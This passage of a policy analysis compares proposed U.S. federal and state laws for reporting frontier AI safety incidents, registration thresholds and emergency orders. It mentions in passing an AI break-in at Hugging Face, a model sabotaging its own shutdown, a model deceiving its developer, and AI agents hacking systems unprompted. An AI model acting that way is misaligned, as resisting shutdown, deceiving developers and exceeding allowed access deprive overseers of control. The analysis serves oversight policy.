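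The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive reports. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company that finished another developer's model would apparently have to count the computing power already used to train it.

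The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred. Both the deadline and the standard match CIRCIA's. Reportable incidents include unauthorized access to model weights and loss of control of a model, even if no one is harmed. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

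Congress would define which companies must report which incidents, leaving Commerce 180 days to set up a way to receive the reports. This avoids most of the delegation that slowed CIRCIA. The under secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold if it covered too many developers, but could not lower it if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Both Commerce bills would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act does not exclude loss of control during testing, and Moran's bill excludes only behavior that a test was designed to elicit. Counting from OpenAI's alarm on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July under the FRONTIER Act and on 26 July under Moran's bill. Even if the Kill Switch Act applied, DHS might not have received a report until 3 August.

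### Incidents, training runs and clusters

None of the three bills would make a developer report a planned training run, or make anyone report a computing cluster.

| | CIRCIA | Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | CISA | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | New under secretary at Commerce |
| Who sets the scope | CISA | Congress, with yearly updates by CISA | Commerce | Congress; Commerce may raise the thresholds |
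| Main deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Subject of reports | Cyber incidents and ransom payments | AI incidents | AI incidents and dangerous capabilities | AI incidents and summaries of risk |
| Maximum fine for a missing report | None | $2 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Planned runs or clusters | No | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department before developing a frontier model. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would have to give its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and renew the registration each year. Every three months, it would have to summarize its assessments of the risks from models it uses internally.

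Commerce would know which large companies were developing AI and what they thought their internal models might do, but not how many chips they had or when their next training run would start. Some companies would also be missing from the register. A company that had completed one training run of 10^26 FLOP would have to report incidents but might not have to register, because under the assumptions used above the run would cost about $139 million in computing time, far less than the $1 billion in spending that triggers registration.

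The three bills are also poorly coordinated. If Congress passed all of them and a model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down, its developer might have to report to two officials at Commerce and one at DHS, on three different deadlines. Moran's bill directs Commerce to minimize duplication, but the Kill Switch Act has no exception for companies that have already reported elsewhere.

The conflict over emergency orders would be worse. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A company that received a DHS shutdown order could therefore argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. Congress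 would need to choose one department to issue these orders, or at least say which department's order prevails.

Commerce's orders would have tighter limits. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. These limits would protect a developer better than the Kill Switch Act's five-day reconsideration by the department that issued the order. Commerce could also act before an incident, whereas DHS would have to wait for one.

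### The case for an AI infrastructure sector

*The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the President should designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, bringing it into the system that CISA already coordinates. The sector would include model developers, data centers, makers of specialized chips and the services that deliver models to customers.

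The argument follows a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. A sector passes if its organizations provide common functions, their disruption could do debilitating harm, existing arrangements fail to manage the risks, and the organizations would gain from working together. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI passes. Other industries depend on models from a handful of companies, so one compromised model could spread a weakness to all the software built on it. Attackers can also poison training data or copy a model's abilities, and the government did not design its existing programs for these threats.

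Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, gave CyberScoop three reasons for putting CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity: the agency's statutory mission, its work with eight existing sectors and its ability to coordinate across departments. CIRCIA's history supports some of these reasons better than others.

CISA's mission fits reports in which an AI company is the victim. If spies stole a developer's model weights through a flaw in widely used software, CISA could warn other companies that use it. In June, the House Committee on Homeland Security pointed to one existing tool, CISA's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Reports of loss of control fit less well, because CISA would have to judge whether the company's own model was safe, and CIRCIA gives it no experience of that.

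CISA works with eight sectors and so has contacts in many industries, but it has lost staff who knew those industries well. Its 2024 proposal also had no specific criterion for data centers. Bob Kolasky, who once led CISA's National Risk Management Center, considers the agency well placed to lead an AI sector. But he warned that the government could not simply add another sector and tell it to work like the others, because the existing 16 "are all over the place in terms of how they're functioning." An AI company might get close support or little more than a mailing list, depending on which sector CISA took as its model.

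The record supports the coordination argument least. CISA can bring departments together, but more than two years after proposing its reporting rule, it had not announced any existing rule that would spare companies a second report. It also had a chance to coordinate on AI when other agencies had to send DHS risk assessments for every sector by January 2024. All of the agencies submitted assessments, but none of the assessments fully covered what a sound one requires, according to GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). GAO recommended that DHS improve its guidance, so it didn't blame the other agencies alone.

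Matt Hayden, the former DHS official who predicted a turf war over AI, based his warning on an earlier attempt to create a sector for space. Everyone in the government had to agree on which agency would lead, which he said made the necessary documents very difficult to complete. Cloud computing companies have sought a similar designation. Hayden still expects the government to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure one day, perhaps within an existing sector, and Kolasky expects the same for OpenAI, Anthropic and data-center operators.

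A designation would give companies access to government threat intelligence and help after an attack, but it would not require them to report anything. CIRCIA takes its sectors from a 2013 directive, so a new seventeenth sector might not fall under the incident reporting rule unless CISA or Congress amended the rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation also mentions mapping the sector's assets, which could produce a partial list of large clusters. If companies supplied the information voluntarily, the list would be least likely to include the owners with the most to hide.

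### Narrower roles for CISA

Two bills that House Republicans introduced in November 2026 would give CISA AI-related work without having it regulate developers. The ROOT CAUSE Act, from Representative Morgan Luttrell of Texas, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the agency. The board would examine major incidents, determine their causes and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. According to ExecutiveGov, it would need a majority vote to open an investigation, it could not regulate companies, and its findings could not expose anyone to liability.

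A board like this could complement incident reports, because an initial report seldom explains why something happened. After the Hugging Face break-in, it could have compared both companies' accounts. DHS had a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, until the Trump administration abolished it in January 2025. ExecutiveGov reported that the decision was part of an effort to cut costs and refocus the department on national security. A board established by federal statute would be harder to abolish, though a department could still leave its seats empty.

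The SECURE IT Act would only confirm DHS's existing lead role in the information technology sector. Its sponsor, Representative Andy Ogles, cited a worldwide Microsoft Outlook outage in support of it. Most frontier developers probably belong to that sector already, so the bill would give them a settled government contact without the dispute Hayden expects over a new sector. It would not cover every data-center owner or chip maker that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to include.

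Both bills suit CISA's record better than the Kill Switch Act does. They rely on its experience of studying attacks and advising companies, and neither requires it to finish a contested rule within 90 days. But they would provide very little oversight of AI development, because an investigations board starts work after the damage has occurred and a sector lead depends on what companies choose to tell it.

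### California and New York

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles homeland security for the state. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law uses the 10^26 threshold to determine which developers it covers but does not require them to report their training runs.

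The FRONTIER Act borrows much of California's wording but covers more incidents. In California, a loss of control or a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only under another test, such as the one for a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services may therefore receive very few reports even if developers have many problems.

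Starting 1 January 2027, the office must publish anonymized summaries of incidents. California's law already shows that a state can give an emergency agency this job, but there will be little evidence of how well the agency does it until the first summary is published.

New York also planned to send AI incident reports to a homeland security agency but later dropped the plan. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no experience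 handling reports yet.

Hochul presented the agreement as a way to build on California's law and create a common standard. That goal explains many of the amendments but not the change of agency, since copying California would have meant keeping the homeland security division. New York may have preferred the financial regulator because it was already used to enforcing an incident reporting rule. Since 2017 the regulator has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it can examine and fine them. The move could also have been part of a political bargain, since the same negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

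If New York did choose its regulator for that experience, the same reasoning would count against CISA, which has yet to enforce a reporting rule against private companies. It would not necessarily favor Commerce, because although BIS enforces export controls, the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would have to build a new office.

California and New York could soon provide a useful comparison between reporting to an emergency agency and reporting to a regulator, but the FRONTIER Act might prevent it. The bill would stop states from imposing their own incident reporting and transparency duties on frontier developers, and Trahan's office names both states' laws, and one in Illinois, as targets. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports, but the bill doesn't give California's emergency office that right.

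### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has come close to becoming law. The Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass it this year, but no committee vote has been reported since. None has been reported for Moran's reporting bill either, whose text dates from 23 June. The FRONTIER Act went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September. The ROOT CAUSE and SECURE IT Acts are only weeks old. All of these bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

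At a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies once they take control of the House, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Representative Maxwell Frost of Florida said companies could not call their models too strong to control while leaving gaps in their own systems. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require testing before release and reports of serious incidents. The organization wants CISA to lead on AI infrastructure, but Plummer said the reports should go to "any relevant federal regulators."

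Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. CIRCIA's rule has taken longer than that. His objection is a good reason to put the main duty and its threshold in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does. It is a weaker reason to have no duty, because a short list of facts about a training run would become obsolete more slowly than detailed safety standards.

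Burlison and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, wanted the government to use existing laws first. Chilson argued that the people who designed the failed test environments should answer for their decisions. But the main federal law against computer hacking requires intent, and in many of the recent cases nobody told the AI agent to break in. Laws that punish harm also don't give officials advance notice of a large training run. The Defense Production Act, an existing law and the basis of the stalled 2024 BIS proposal, could provide that notice.

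Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, two Democrats and a Republican, have outlined a SAFE AI Act. It would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and disclose how they use AI to do their own research and development. That disclosure would cover work for which training compute is a poor measure, but Johnson's account of the outline includes no duty to report clusters or training runs.
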